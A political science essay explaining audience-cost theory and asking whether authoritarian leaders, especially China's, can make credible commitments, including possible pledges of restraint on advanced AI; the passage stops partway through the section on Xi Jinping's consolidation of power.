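# Audience costs in authoritarian regimes and the commitments of Chinese leaders

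## What are audience costs, and why were democracies thought to have more of them?

An audience cost is the domestic penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment, beyond any penalty for the policy itself. A prime minister who vows to defend an ally and then does nothing may lose some support because the ally fell, and some more because of the broken vow. Only the second loss is an audience cost. The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), where he used it to explain how governments in a military crisis come to believe each other's threats.

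The idea fits democracies easily because voters there can remove a leader. It is less clear why anyone would believe a promise from a leader whom voters cannot remove. This matters for China and advanced AI. If governments ever agree not to build or deploy certain AI systems, each will want reason to think the others will comply, and a Chinese leader faces no competitive election in which a broken promise could count against him.

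Talk alone rarely settles such doubts. A government that would never fight over an island still gains if its rival thinks it would, and a government that plans to keep building a weapon gains if its rival thinks it has stopped. Such statements are cheap talk, which governments can make and break without penalty, so insincere governments can make them as easily as sincere ones. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal more credible. A government can incur a sunk cost when it sends the signal, whatever it does later; mobilising troops is the usual example. Or it can tie its hands by creating a cost that it incurs only if it breaks the commitment. Audience costs are of the second kind, and their advantage over mobilisation is that a leader who keeps his word never incurs them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*,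 traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to threaten war credibly in defence of interests all over the world.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which two sides hold out at rising cost until one gives way. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. Neither knows the other's resolve, meaning how much the other will bear before giving way. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, describe two costs of backing down in this model. The first is the loss of the disputed issue, which is the same whenever the leader concedes. The second grows during the crisis and includes the punishment domestic audiences impose on a leader for backing away from a public demand or a show of force.

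The argument depends on the penalty for backing down, which grows with each public step. A leader who does not intend to fight therefore has reason to drop out early, and one who keeps escalating is more likely to be willing to fight. Escalation also changes the leader's own incentives. At some point the penalty for retreat outweighs the expected losses from war, and a leader who would have conceded earlier now prefers to fight. Once the other side sees this, its best course is to concede. If both sides reach that point before either has learned enough about the other, they can end up fighting over stakes that neither thought worth a war at the start.

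In the model, the visible balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account when they decided to enter. From then on, the outcome depends on relative audience costs, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

Fearon expected democracies to have higher audience costs. An elected leader's opponents have every reason to criticize a national humiliation, and they can do so in front of voters. He inferred that democracies should signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, and that this might ease the mutual fear that drives even peaceful states to arm against each other. According to Snyder and Borghard, the theory also predicts that democracies should make fewer half-hearted probes and that crises involving them should take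 fewer steps to resolve.

The model alone does not imply any of this. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, reduces it to five premises: backing down carries an extra cost; that cost grows with escalation; it can grow until the leader prefers war to conceding; the leader has no other means of coercion; and the attempt to coerce does not raise the opponent's own cost of conceding. None of these premises involves elections. Fearon added the link to democracy separately, as a "plausible working hypothesis". The model also does not explain why an audience would punish a retreat that it might itself prefer. Later writers suggested that citizens want to restore the country's credibility, or that they take a failed bluff as a sign of incompetence. Slantchev thinks it is quite difficult to make such explanations work once leaders, opponents and citizens all act strategically.

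### A worked example

Fearon analyzes crises in which governments make threats. A restraint pledge is a public promise not to do something that would increase one's own power, and it is meant to reassure others that a government intends to cooperate or hold back. Snyder and Borghard note that the literature generally treats threats and promises differently, and they test only threats. The logic of tied hands should still apply to restraint pledges, and a few invented numbers can illustrate how.

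Suppose a leader can pledge not to build a certain weapon. If foreign governments believe the pledge, their goodwill is worth 5 to him. Building the weapon is worth 4 to a "tempted" leader and 12 to an "ambitious" one, and foreign governments cannot tell which kind he is.

| What the leader does | Tempted leader | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges and keeps the pledge | 5 | 5 |
| Pledges and breaks it, no audience cost | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
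| Pledges and breaks it, audience cost of 6 | 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 | 5 + 12 − 6 = 11 |
| Makes no pledge and builds | 4 | 12 |

With no audience cost, both leaders would like to pledge and then build. Foreign governments can work this out, so they disregard the pledge and neither leader gets the 5. The tempted leader builds his weapon and ends up with 4.

Now suppose the domestic penalty for breaking a pledge is 6. The tempted leader gets 5 by keeping a pledge, 3 by breaking one and 4 by staying silent, so he makes the pledge and keeps it. The ambitious leader gets 12 by staying silent and at most 11 by pledging, so he stays silent. Only a leader who will keep a pledge now makes one, so foreigners can safely believe it. The tempted leader's payoff also rises from 4 to 5. Because the prospect of punishment makes him better off, a leader might work to create it.

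To screen out insincere pledges, the audience cost must exceed the value of being believed. A leader who plans to cheat gains 5 from the deception, so he does better to make no pledge if the penalty is above 5. To bind a leader who has already pledged, the cost must exceed his gain from breaking the pledge, which is 4 for the tempted leader and 12 for the ambitious one. At a cost of 4.5, the tempted leader would keep his pledge, but the ambitious one would pledge and cheat, because that gets him 12.5 and making no pledge gets him 12. A foreign government that heard a pledge would not know which leader had made it.

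The second rule still matters after the first has had its effect, because the gain from breaking a pledge can change. If a leader pledged sincerely when the weapon was worth 4 to him, but two years later it is worth 10, a penalty of 6 will no longer keep him from breaking the pledge.

The example also assumes that foreign governments know about the 6. If they do not, they ignore the pledge as before. The requirement that foreign governments can see that a leader could face punishment at home is called the visibility condition. It is one of three conditions that the political scientist Jessica Weeks later set out for autocracies. The arithmetic is the same whoever does the punishing. It might be a mass audience of ordinary citizens, whose disapproval reaches the leadership through protest, online comment or falling support, or an elite audience of officials, officers and party leaders, whose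 support a ruler needs and who might remove or weaken him.

### What surveys show

Michael Tomz directly tested the basic assumption in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a survey experiment in the United States. Respondents read about a hypothetical invasion of one country by another. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The United States stayed out in both versions, so disapproval of staying out cannot explain the difference. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the result matters much in practice, but they acknowledge that Tomz's respondents gave the reasons the theory requires, which were inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

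The finding has been replicated outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Jessica Weeks and Chagai Weiss (2025) ran the same experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with roughly 2,000 people in each country for this comparison. (Chagai Weiss is not Jessica Chen Weiss, who has written on nationalist protest in China.) Threatening and then retreating lowered approval of the leader in all seven countries. The average drop, reported in the supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, was 0.66 on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation, and ranged from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. The American drop was 0.64, less than half the 1.36 in the smaller US study that the team was repeating. So the direction of the effect looks solid, but its size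 was probably overstated at first. The team deliberately chose only democracies because the theory concerned voters; other researchers have put related questions to Chinese citizens.

In the 2016 US study behind this replication, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that, unlike a leader who stays out, one who threatens force and then retreats has both broken his word and made a threat, which some citizens dislike in itself. The inconsistency penalty is the part of the disapproval that comes from breaking his word. When Bassan-Nygate and colleagues measured the reaction to belligerence separately, even its direction varied from country to country. The headline figures therefore don't measure disapproval of the broken word alone.

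A lower rating in a survey also may not translate into a political penalty. Snyder and Borghard point out that a survey draws respondents' attention to the leader's failure, which news coverage may not do. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, add that most citizens know little about foreign policy, so a leader may have trouble creating an audience cost even when he wants one. Leaders can also reduce the penalty by justifying their decision to back down. In an American experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard discuss, the penalty shrank sharply when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent.

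### The historians' objection

The evidence for audience costs is much weaker outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who suffered politically at home for making an empty threat, and found hardly any. They had deliberately favoured cases that should suit the theory, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved a clear ultimatum.

Part of their explanation is that leaders take care to avoid committing themselves through their threats. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed a government to anything it was not already committed to. Leaders warned of grave consequences but did not specify when, where or how they would act. If they had to retreat, they could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, that a token gesture had fulfilled the threat, or that the facts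 had changed. For example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

The other part concerns what publics care about. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where leaders did suffer, the public had wanted a hard line from the outset. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile, the British public and much of the cabinet were already demanding firmness when Lord Salisbury published the diplomatic correspondence. Publishing it made retreat harder, and some scholars read this as a textbook case of a leader tying his own hands. If citizens judge the policy and care little whether it matches the leader's earlier words, audience costs add only slightly to a penalty the leader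 would have faced anyway.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from a different set of cases. The course notes *Audience costs* quote him as choosing great-power crises, with at least one democracy involved, "that were settled without war". In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders prefer not to bind themselves in public, and that when they do, their opponents take no notice. Slantchev replies that these two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders have no reason to avoid public commitments if those commitments don't bind them, and an opponent would be foolish to ignore commitments that do. This is a good argument but not a decisive one, since leaders have other motives for vagueness. As Slantchev grants, an explicit threat can provoke the opponent or draw in third parties.

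A more basic problem is that audience costs leave little trace when they deter leaders from breaking pledges. In the example above, with a penalty of 6, nobody breaks a pledge, so nobody is punished. A historian would find no punished leader in the archives, although the penalty explains everyone's behaviour. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, made this selection problem central to the debate by arguing that the larger the cost, the less often anyone observes it. Snyder and Borghard answer that this defence of the theory goes too far. The mechanism needs a real risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes get caught bluffing, so the consequences should show up now and then. Gartzke and Lupu doubt that archives would reveal much even then. A leader who inflamed the public in order to tie his own hands would be unlikely to write the plan down, since a public that learned of it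 would be less likely to react as he intended.

My reading of this exchange would be too generous to either camp if it treated silence in the record as support.

 Missing punishments are weak evidence against audience costs, and they are no evidence at all that a given leader faces one.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to get around the problem statistically. It starts from a game in which leaders foresee the penalty and act accordingly, then estimates the size of penalty for each of 125 countries that best reproduces the record of who started disputes, stood firm or backed down. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the game describes leaders' behavior. The size of the penalty is related to regime type, but also to press freedom and the rules for removing an executive, so "democracy" is a rough label for several different things.

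Earlier statistical work had found that democracies back down less often and meet less resistance when they start disputes. Gartzke and Lupu caution that whatever makes a country democratic may also produce these advantages, and that the usual data sets include many disputes in which nobody made a threat. They also note that audience costs could matter even if Fearon was wrong about who has them, provided that autocrats can create them too. Slantchev observes that Trachtenberg's own cases offer some support for this. Two of them involve governments whose ministers did not owe their posts to elections. In 1878 nationalist and pan-Slav feeling pushed the Russian government into refusing concessions until it was isolated and close to war with Britain. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist opinion with threats over Morocco, and his government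 suffered serious political damage at home when it settled for less.

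## Can elites punish an autocrat who goes back on his word?

In 2008 Jessica Weeks offered a general theory that covers unelected governments such as Russia's in 1878 and Germany's in 1911. She argued that autocrats also depend on people who can remove them, but that these people are fewer and sit inside the regime, as party secretaries, generals or ministers. Fearon had already counted rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that have mattered historically, but the researchers who followed him mostly left them out and ranked countries by how democratic they were.

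Weeks argued that most autocrats can incur audience costs, and that stable democracies have no general advantage over them in making threats believable. Her main exceptions are regimes in which one person can stop everyone else from organising, and regimes so new or unstable that foreigners cannot tell who holds power.

### The three conditions

Weeks's theory requires a domestic group with both the means and the incentive to act together against the leader. Its members must think it worse for him to make a threat and back down than never to make one. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the group could punish him, a requirement called the visibility condition.

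Both a parliament and a politburo can meet these requirements. An audience of insiders does not even need a free press, because a ruler would find it hard to hide from his colleagues that he had issued an ultimatum and then dropped it.

Most of Weeks's theory concerns elites' ability to act together, because she thinks autocracies differ most in this respect. She assumes that domestic audiences dislike seeing a leader back down about equally everywhere, because she sees no theoretical reason why party leaders or generals would care less than voters about the country's credibility or the leader's competence.

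She considers the threat of punishment visible enough if a foreign government knows that the elite audience has the means and the incentives to punish the leader. The government does not need to know what that audience thinks of a particular policy. Her evidence includes what an ordinary reader of the London *Times* could have learned about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In 1961 the paper asked whether a military clique was putting pressure on him. After the Cuban missile crisis it reported criticism at home over his removal of the missiles, and in the spring of 1963 it reported a crisis in his standing and then a recovery. The coverage implied that others had a say in whether Khrushchev kept his job. A reader interested in North Korea would have learned that Kim Il Sung had once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo.

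Visibility is also why Weeks expects new democracies to have trouble signaling resolve. Their constitutions may let parliament dismiss the government, but until someone has tested the rules, foreigners cannot know whether the leader would obey them.

### Removing a leader as a stag hunt

Weeks compares removing a leader to the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without his partner gets nothing. Each hunter therefore wants to do what the other is doing, and the difficulty is finding out what that is. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by betraying the other no matter what the other does.

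Suppose, for illustration, that an official's payoff is 4 if he joins a successful move against the leader, 2 if he does nothing, and 0 if he acts but his colleagues do not. If he thinks the chance that they will act is *p*, his expected payoff from joining them is 4*p*, so he will join only if *p* is above one half. That threshold is harder to reach when more people must act. If nine colleagues must all act, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all nine act is only 39%. Because this is below one half, the official does nothing, although nearly all his colleagues want the leader gone.

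Talking could solve the problem, since people who want the same outcome have no reason to lie to each other about it, but a leader who controls the security services can make talking dangerous. If any colleague might be an informer, officials will praise the leader in public whatever they think in private, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, and each official's estimate of *p* will stay low. The security services also raise the value that *p* must reach before an official will join. If a failed plot means prison or death, valued at −8, the official will join only when 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, which means *p* must be above five sixths.

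A ruler's control of appointments weakens officials' incentive to act against him. Officials who owe their careers to the ruler may expect to fall with him. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, and Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung filled high offices with relatives. If a successful coup would be worth only 1 to such an official and lying low is worth 2, he will lie low even if he is sure his colleagues would act. A ruler can also move officials from post to post so that none builds an independent following, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile.

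Weeks's main example of an elite that could punish its leader is the Soviet Union after Stalin. The party had stripped the KGB, the secret police, of most of its power to try and sentence people, and Khrushchev had no police force of his own. The officials who planned his removal in 1964 waited until they had the support of the KGB, majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium (the party's top decision-making body), and officials across the regional party organisation. Because the KGB was relatively independent of Khrushchev, he did not learn of the plot in time to punish anyone. Nearly all top officials kept their positions afterwards, which helps explain why they were willing to take part. Members of Argentina's military junta similarly removed three presidents between 1976 and 1983.

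Khrushchev's fall is good evidence that Soviet elites could punish a leader, but weaker evidence that they punished him for breaking his word. He fell two years after withdrawing the missiles from Cuba, and his colleagues had many other complaints, including his farm policy and his repeated reorganisations of the party. Weeks's argument requires only that elites be able to punish a leader, because a foreign government might believe a threat if there were a real chance of punishment. But elites who can remove a leader will not necessarily do so over a broken commitment. Weeks supports that step with a brief argument that elites dislike backing down as much as voters do.

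### The record of military disputes

Weeks tested the theory on the Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, which records threats and uses of force between states since 1816. She looked at whether the target of a threat or attack responded militarily at all. A target should be less likely to do so if it believes the challenger means what it says. Kenneth Schultz had used the same measure in earlier work that found an advantage for democracies.

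Weeks's innovation was to distinguish between types of autocracy. She drew on the work of the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who had classified regimes by answering a set of yes-or-no questions about each one. In a single-party regime, the party has some influence over policy, controls most access to power and government jobs, and has working local organisations. In a military regime, an officer or former officer governs with the support of the military establishment, and senior officers have some routine way to influence policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security apparatus, and access to high office depends on his favour. Weeks put any hybrid with a personalist element into the personalist group. She also added categories for cases that Geddes had not coded, including monarchies, regimes less than three years old, and a residual group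 of "mixed" non-democracies.

The table gives her estimates of how often targets resisted between 1946 and 1999, adjusted for the balance of power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Regime of the challenger | Who could punish its leader | Predicted chance that the target resists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters and parliament | about .27 |
| Single-party regime | Party leaders | about .27 |
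| Military regime | Senior officers | about .37 |
| New democracy | Unclear to outsiders | .44 |
| Personalist regime | Nobody able to coordinate | .48 |

Weeks found that targets were about 1.8 times as likely to resist a personalist regime as a stable democracy or a single-party regime. Democracies appeared to have an advantage when she grouped all autocracies together, but they did no better than single-party regimes once she separated the types.

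These estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The range of uncertainty for military regimes includes .27, so they may do as well as democracies. In these predictions, only personalist regimes and autocracies in transition differ from stable democracies at the 95% confidence level. The firmest result is therefore that personalist regimes meet more resistance. The claim that single-party regimes match democracies is based on the lack of a detectable difference, although the two estimates are almost identical.

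The mixed non-democracies are awkward for the theory. Their predicted rate is also about .27, and before Weeks added her controls they met the least resistance of any type. They include apartheid South Africa and other countries that have little in common. Weeks says there is no reason to think their leaders had unusual power over the elite, but nobody had applied Geddes's questions, which are used to identify such power in other regimes, to check whether elites in these countries could punish the leader.

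Weeks tried to rule out several other explanations. She controlled for energy use per head, a measure of economic development, in case the "personalist" label was only picking out weak states. She also considered whether standard figures exaggerate these regimes' military strength, since dictators who fear coups sometimes weaken their own armies, and targets may resist because they know this. She argued that errors in measuring the challenger's share of military capabilities should not matter much, because that share does not predict resistance when personalist regimes are left out.

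Her results also held when she excluded the countries most often involved in disputes, including China, the Soviet Union, the United States, India and Israel, both one at a time and in combination. Because the pattern does not depend on China, it is weak evidence about China itself. If power in China has since moved from party bodies to one man, the bottom row of the table may be a better guide than the second.

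### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

In later work, Weeks replaced Geddes's categories with her own. *Checks and Balances*, a course chapter that reanalyses Weeks's data, describes these categories as separating regimes first by whether an elite audience constrains the leader, and then by whether civilians or soldiers rule.

| | Elites can constrain the leader | Elites cannot constrain the leader |
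|---|---|---|
| Civilian regime | Machine | Boss |
| Military regime | Junta | Strongman |

The new categories matter because the people who constrain a leader may want different things. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) argues that the civilian officials who make up a machine's audience are more sceptical of using force than the officers who make up a junta's. Bosses and strongmen face no effective domestic audience, so their decisions depend much more on their own views.

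The categories also matter when a foreign policy fails. Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that some authoritarian leaders face punishment at home for such failures, while others can survive all but the most serious military defeats. Her cases include Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Stalin's Soviet Union, the Argentine junta during the Falklands War, and communist North Vietnam. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on the book in which one contributor concluded that machines can be as peaceful as democracies.

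This later work strengthens the case that elites can act against a leader, but it complicates the theory of audience costs. In 2008 Weeks could set aside elites' preferences because she assumed that they all disliked backing down from a threat. If civilian officials are wary of war, they may punish a leader who starts one and loses it, yet be relieved when he backs down from a rash threat. Because punishment for a lost war is also punishment for the policy, it does not show that anyone would have objected to the leader failing to do what he said.

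The difference is greater for a pledge of restraint. An official who is ashamed when his government backs down may be pleased when it secretly builds something it had promised not to build, because the breach makes the country stronger. Weeks refers to both threats and promises when she explains why her theory matters, but the dispute data contain threats and uses of force, so they cannot show how elites respond to a broken promise of restraint.

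### Does low resistance show audience costs?

Weeks's measure counts any target that makes no military response as not resisting. But such a target may not have given way. It may have answered the threat with sanctions or a protest note, or ignored it, and a target that ignores a threat has not found it credible.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) examined the data sets that researchers most often use to argue that democracies make more effective threats, and found few successful democratic threats in them. They judged the evidence for a democratic advantage to be surprisingly weak. This seems to support Weeks, who also doubts that advantage, but if the record of disputes is a poor guide to whether democratic threats work, it is also a poor guide to whether single-party regimes do just as well.

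The high resistance to personalist regimes is harder to dismiss, since random errors in the data would tend to hide a difference between regimes. But audience costs are only one possible explanation. A leader who must answer to colleagues may avoid disputes in which the target is likely to fight back. He may also get better advice than a ruler whose subordinates are afraid to contradict him. Weeks herself considers whether personalist regimes have less to gain from war. In each case, targets would respond differently to the two kinds of regime even if no one ever punished a leader for breaking his word.

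Her results count against a rival theory from Schultz, who argued that legal opposition parties make a government's threats more informative because other countries can see whether the opposition supports them. His theory cannot explain why targets rarely resist threats from single-party regimes, which usually ban public opposition.

### What the audience knows, and what it wants

An audience can punish a broken commitment only if it finds out about it. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, formally models this problem with ordinary citizens as the audience. They want to remove a leader who has chosen a policy they would have rejected had they known what he knew. The leader has a reason to hide such a choice, so citizens look to the opposition and the media for information.

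In a harsh autocracy, where the leader can easily repress dissent, the opposition endorses everything the leader does because it fears punishment, so citizens learn nothing from its praise. In a democracy, where the leader would lose too much by using repression, the opposition can safely attack every policy, good or bad, so citizens learn little from its criticism. The opposition's behaviour is informative only in mixed regimes, where the leader can credibly threaten to repress some dissent but not all of it. Slantchev therefore expects audience costs to be "nearly non-existent in autocracies", to rise sharply in mixed regimes, and to fall again in democracies.

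Independent media can partly make up for what citizens fail to learn from politicians. In one numerical example, Slantchev varies how reliably the media expose a bad policy. When the media are unreliable, the chance that the leader persists with the policy starts at about 12% if citizens are biased against him, and rises to 100% as they come to favour him. When the media are very accurate, the chance never exceeds about 5%. The model implies that a popular leader in a country with little media freedom will find it hardest to create audience costs.

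Philip Potter and Matthew Baum reached a compatible conclusion about democracies in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*. Countries with more major parties tend to have more people ready to expose a leader's foreign policy blunders, but this helps only if the public can hear them through the mass media. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with both more parties and public access to mass media had more success with their threats, while elections alone did not guarantee that success.

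Weeks can accept much of this, because the elites in her theory do not depend on newspapers. Controlled media may keep citizens from learning that a ruler has retreated, but not the officials who were present when he made the decision. Slantchev also identifies a difficulty that better information does not remove. If a leader and his audience have the same goals and knowledge, he will do what they would have done in his place, so they have no reason to punish him. A politburo that approved both a bluff and the later retreat is close to this situation.

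Weeks argues that even officials who supported the retreat may gain by removing the leader afterwards, if a new one can restore the country's credibility. This works only if foreigners distrust the leader rather than the regime. If the whole leadership took part in the bluff, they may not trust a successor chosen from it any more than they trusted him. A secret breach of an AI pledge would raise the same problem, because the officials most certain to know about it would include those who had authorised it.

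Weeks treats Argentina's junta as an elite audience that repeatedly removed its own presidents, while Slantchev classifies Argentina at the time of the Falklands War as a mixed regime, because economic failure and the brutality of the regime's campaign against its opponents had split the armed forces. The public was furious when newspapers reported in June 1982 that the garrison on the islands had surrendered. The military replaced President Leopoldo Galtieri and later gave up power to a civilian government. Officers removed him, but popular anger may have forced them to, so the case does not show that elites would have acted without it. Galtieri also fell after carrying out a threat and losing the war, rather than after backing down.

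### Direct estimates of the penalty

Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco avoided the problem of interpreting resistance by estimating each country's penalty directly in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*. They used monthly records of 179 pairs of countries between 1993 and 2007. When they compared the results with Weeks's categories, they found that personalist regimes and bosses had smaller penalties than democracies, as she predicted. Machines had somewhat larger penalties than democracies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

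This is useful support because it comes from a different method and mostly from later disputes. Democracies still had larger penalties on average than autocracies, as one would expect if many autocrats face no effective audience.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also looked for the features of a country that best predict its penalty. Among the most autocratic countries, the best predictor was whether the law provided a way to remove the executive. Countries with no such provisions, such as Saudi Arabia, had an average penalty of 8, while those that had them, including China and Vietnam, averaged 12. The units have no meaning outside the model, but 12 is close to the average for democracies that have an international rival. Voters in those democracies may give their leaders more freedom to retreat when a dangerous enemy is involved.

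The 12 is a group average, not a measurement of China, and a legal provision for removing a leader may exist without anyone daring to use it. The data also end five years before Xi Jinping became party leader. Estimates for single countries can look odd, too. Turkmenistan, which one man ruled for nearly the whole period, appears among the autocracies with substantial penalties. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that autocrats in weak states may face a real threat of removal. That could be right, but it fits poorly with the idea that concentrated personal power protects a ruler from punishment.

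The penalty in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model is also broader than an audience cost as defined here, because a country incurs it by backing down whether or not its leader had made a public commitment. They deliberately leave open what causes it. National humiliation, anger at losing the dispute and disapproval of a broken promise could all contribute, and the estimates do not separate them.

### What people in the target country perceive

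The visibility condition concerns what foreigners believe, while all of this evidence concerns whether a leader would be punished or how targets behave. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested part of the condition directly in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. The Cuban missile crisis prompted their study. President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, but historians have found little sign that Khrushchev gave American domestic politics much weight.

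In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,404 people in the United States. Each respondent read about a dispute set in 2035 over an American military base in "Country B". In about half of the cases, the leader of neighbouring Country A threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw it, and in the rest the leader made no threat. In every version, the United States kept its base and Country A took no military action. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. They randomised its military strength, motives and location so that respondents would not, for example, picture the dictatorship in the Middle East and the democracy in Europe.

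Respondents first judged whether Country A would attack if the United States refused to withdraw. After learning how the crisis ended, they judged whether the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled it.

| Effect of a threat, in percentage points | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who thought an attack likely | +21.8 | +23.7 |
| Respondents who thought Country A's people approved after it did nothing | −27.1 | −30.0 |

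Across both regimes combined, an empty threat lowered perceived approval by 28.6 points. Respondents in a target country therefore expected a foreign public to disapprove of a leader who bluffed. Both differences between democracy and dictatorship were small, and neither was statistically significant. Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both commit themselves to a threat by raising audience costs.

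The experiment supports a narrower claim, because respondents judged whether ordinary people would approve of the leader, not whether anyone could remove him. Americans may assume that people everywhere dislike a leader who makes empty threats, without thinking that a dictator has much to fear from their dislike. Respondents also thought an attack was more likely after a threat, but this does not show that they expected the leader to be punished at home for backing down. A threat can make an attack seem more likely simply by revealing what a government wants, and a leader might also worry about his reputation abroad.

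Officials may respond as the public did, since an earlier study found that members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve much as the American public did. But Takei and colleagues cite research by Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A president who already believes that a rival cannot be trusted may pay little attention to that rival's domestic politics.

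The results also fit poorly with Weeks's theory, although they are consistent with her view that democracies have no advantage. She expects foreigners to distinguish a ruler whose colleagues could remove him from one who controls their careers and the police. Respondents were told only that Country A had a dictator, which suggests the second kind of ruler, and they found his threat as credible as a democracy's. A closer test would use officials as respondents. It would tell some that the party leadership could remove the leader and others that he had appointed that leadership himself, then ask whether he was likely to keep a promise.

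## Does Xi Jinping still answer to anyone who could punish him?

On paper, the Chinese Communist Party can dismiss its leader. Every five years, a party congress elects a Central Committee, which had 205 full members after the 2022 congress. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee of the most senior leaders, and the general secretary, who is China's top leader. In practice, the sitting leaders draw up the lists of candidates, so the people who formally choose the leader mostly owe their jobs to him or his colleagues. The political scientist Susan Shirk called this reciprocal accountability. It constrains a general secretary when several leaders have followers on the Central Committee, because he has to keep all of them reasonably content, but it constrains him little once he has chosen nearly all the members himself.

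China belonged with the single-party regimes in the decades that Weeks's data cover, and the targets of those regimes resisted much less often than the targets of personalist ones. Whether China still belongs in that group depends on what Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, has done to the officials who might act against him.

### Who could check a leader before 2012

Deng Xiaoping dominated Chinese politics from the late 1970s without ever holding the party's top formal post, general secretary. His authority came from his revolutionary record and from chairing the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the army. He and a handful of other veterans with comparable records, known as the party elders, forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, largely because they thought both men had been too soft on student protest and liberal ideas.

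The elders kept their influence after they gave up their jobs. In 1992 Deng, who by then held no office, toured southern China and criticised the slow pace of economic reform, and Zhao's cautious successor, Jiang Zemin, then backed faster reform. Jiang stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission for almost two years after handing the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002. Hu also had to work with a nine-member Standing Committee in which each member ran his own area of policy. From 2007 Zhou Yongkang, not Hu, oversaw the police and the courts. A general secretary in that position is vulnerable in the way Khrushchev was in 1964, because he may not hear of a plot in time to stop it.

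By custom, leaders aged 68 or over stepped down at the next congress, and a general secretary served two five-year terms. An official in his fifties could therefore expect his career to outlast the current leader's, so his future depended less on that leader's survival in office. Foreign governments could follow much of this, and knew roughly when a leader would leave and often who would replace him.

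China in these decades met Weeks's conditions fairly well, but unevenly. The elders could punish a general secretary, but it is hard to name anyone who could have punished Deng. The elders removed Hu Yaobang and Zhao, but not for breaking a promise to a foreign government.

The historian Joseph Torigian thinks outsiders overrate how far China built lasting political rules after Mao. He discusses the failures of institutionalisation in that period in a Wire China interview, *Joseph Torigian on Making Sense of Chinese Politics* (2022), and his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* covers the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. Hu Yaobang's fall fits this view, because the meeting that forced him out included elders who were not on the Politburo. If particular elders, rather than rules, limited a leader, those limits would weaken as the elders died or lost interest.

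Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert compared leadership transitions across autocracies in *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?* (2023). They found that a new leader was less likely to overturn power-sharing arrangements when the "old guard" of retired leaders and party elders could still oversee him. According to a summary by the public radio organisation PRI (2022), they argue that power-sharing in China lasted for more than three decades after Mao's death, until Hu Jintao left office in 2012 unpopular and unable to keep any personal authority. Jiang Zemin is an awkward case for this argument because he lived until November 2022 and still had associates in high office when Xi took over, yet he did not prevent the end of power-sharing. However, he was 86 in 2012 and had held no formal post for years.

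### What Xi changed

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission on the same day, so he never had to wait for his predecessor to give up the army. He then ran an anti-corruption drive through the party's discipline commission, which can detain officials without going to court. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, puts the number detained at more than 100,000 and describes them as a mixture of the obviously corrupt and those who stood in his way. Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, received a life sentence in 2015, even though custom had previously protected former Standing Committee members like him from prosecution.

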